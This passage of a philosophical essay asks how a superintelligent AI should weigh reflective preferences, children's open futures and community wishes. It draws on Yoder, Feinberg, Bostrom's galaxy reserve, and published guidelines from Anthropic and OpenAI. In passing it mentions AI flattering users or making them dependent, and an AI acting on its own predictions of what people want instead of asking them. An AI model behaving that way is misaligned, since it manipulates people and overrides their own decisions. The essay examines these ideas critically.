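An adult can agree to live in a community that never mentions mathematics, but her children haven't agreed to it. Nozick thought children must somehow learn about the alternatives, but he noted that a community might consider it important that they don't hear about a very different community a hundred miles away.

The US Supreme Court decided a case like this in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when it allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because the court had considered the parents' wishes without finding out what most of the children wanted. He wrote that a child who wished to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer would have to break with the Amish tradition.

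In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Feinberg argued that children have some rights "in trust". A child can't yet choose a career or a religion, but adults can violate her future right to choose by closing off the options before she grows up. An AI that followed this principle would teach Ana some mathematics while she is a girl, and perhaps offer her a year away from the village at eighteen and keep her place open.

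The villagers may reply that this changes the life they want to pass on. A girl who has studied among strangers is less likely to feel that the village is simply where she belongs, and some of its closeness may depend on that feeling. The AI can't settle the dispute by asking what Ana would want on reflection, because the answer depends partly on how she grows up. She may be more likely to endorse staying if she is raised in the village than if she has a cosmopolitan upbringing.

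No upbringing is neutral, but some are easier to correct. At thirty, a woman who learned mathematics at school can settle in the village much more easily than one who learned none can become a mathematician, even with a superintelligent tutor. This is a good reason to prioritise children's future options over a community's wish for them to stay. Doing so doesn't require the AI to show them every possible life, which would be impossible in one childhood.

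### Reserving part of the universe

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers dividing up space. Suppose the morally best outcome were to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure, which would leave no room for people. He suggests that a superintelligence could use almost the entire accessible universe this way and set aside a small part, perhaps the Milky Way, where humans could build civilisations lasting billions of years. Even if value is proportional to resources, setting aside one galaxy would sacrifice almost none of the possible value.

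Bostrom was weighing human interests against the demands of morality, but the same idea could separate the simple life from more ambitious aims. The reserve might contain the Earth and the nearest stars, with villages for everyone who wants one, while people's reflective choices determined what happened elsewhere. This resembles MacAskill's trade between people with modest and ambitious aims, except that the AI's makers would set the reserve aside in advance, which would also protect people with no bargaining power.

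Dividing space satisfies people who care mainly about what happens near them, but not someone who objects to suffering anywhere, since she still cares what others do in the remaining galaxies. It can also favour whoever moves first. If the villagers' descendants want to settle other galaxies after a million years, those galaxies may already be occupied. The makers could keep some galaxies empty for them, which many people outside the reserve would consider a small sacrifice, but they would have to do it before anyone else moved in.

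### What AI developers have written down

Researchers and companies writing about existing AI systems have begun to combine concern for welfare with respect for reflective choice. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, criticise current safety work for providing a "floor without ceiling". A model can avoid every prohibited output and still flatter people or make them dependent on it. They want AI to actively support human flourishing, which they take to include pleasure, fulfilled desires, goods such as friendship, and the development of character.

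Laukkonen and colleagues don't rank these goods, so their proposal doesn't settle whether Ana should leave. They want users and communities to decide what flourishing means for them. One person might choose an AI that simply follows instructions, while another might authorise hers to hold her to her long-term goals. They call this "consented guidance" and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. Unlike Yudkowsky, they don't assume that people's ideas of a good life would converge on a coherent endpoint, and they consider many AI systems serving many purposes rather than one that shapes the whole future.

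They also want researchers to follow users over long periods to see whether an AI helps them grow or makes them dependent on it. They say current tests of flourishing mostly score answers to single questions. Such tests couldn't detect whether a year of advice had left Ana better or worse at making up her own mind.

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it to train its Claude models. Amanda Askell is the main author, and Joe Carlsmith, whose doubts about idealised values came up earlier, wrote significant parts. Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude should not encourage people to rely on it unless they "would endorse on reflection" doing so. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write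 it, and so may endorse relying on Claude. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about them having other people to turn to.

This gives reflection a much smaller role than the idealised-preference target does. Claude has to consider what a user would endorse when it decides how to help her, but it may not make her decisions for her on that basis. Anthropic also wants Claude not to be paternalistic or dishonest.

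OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, the company aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. It published a major revision on 29 October 2026, whose five core values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*). According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI also added principles meant to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act. If a user wants help comparing job offers, the model may consider that she once mentioned wanting predictable hours, but it must tell her about the assumption and let her correct it.

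Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* reports that the model should now also check with a user when it expects that she might not endorse her own request on reflection, or when it notices an opportunity she might want. A model that followed this rule would mention mathematics to Ana and wait for her answer, whereas an AI with the idealised-preference target might act on its prediction. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. He also regrets, as Prinzing presumably would, that OpenAI removed a section telling the model to love humanity, which OpenAI had classed as guidance on style.

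These documents govern present systems, not a superintelligence, and they describe what the companies intend rather than what they have achieved. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Anthropic wrote the constitution for current, general-access models and expects parts of it to look mistaken later. It tells Claude to put human oversight ahead of its other values during the present period of development, because training is unreliable and Claude's values might be wrong. That reason would no longer apply if engineers could make an AI pursue its target faithfully, though people might still have chosen the wrong target.

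Checking with the user is a sensible rule for an assistant that gives advice, because the user can ignore the advice or switch to another company's model. A superintelligence that ran the hospitals and allocated galaxies would constantly make decisions for people who had never asked it anything. Even if it asked Ana about her own choices, such as whether to study mathematics, it couldn't ask her unborn great-grandchildren whether to keep a galaxy free for them.
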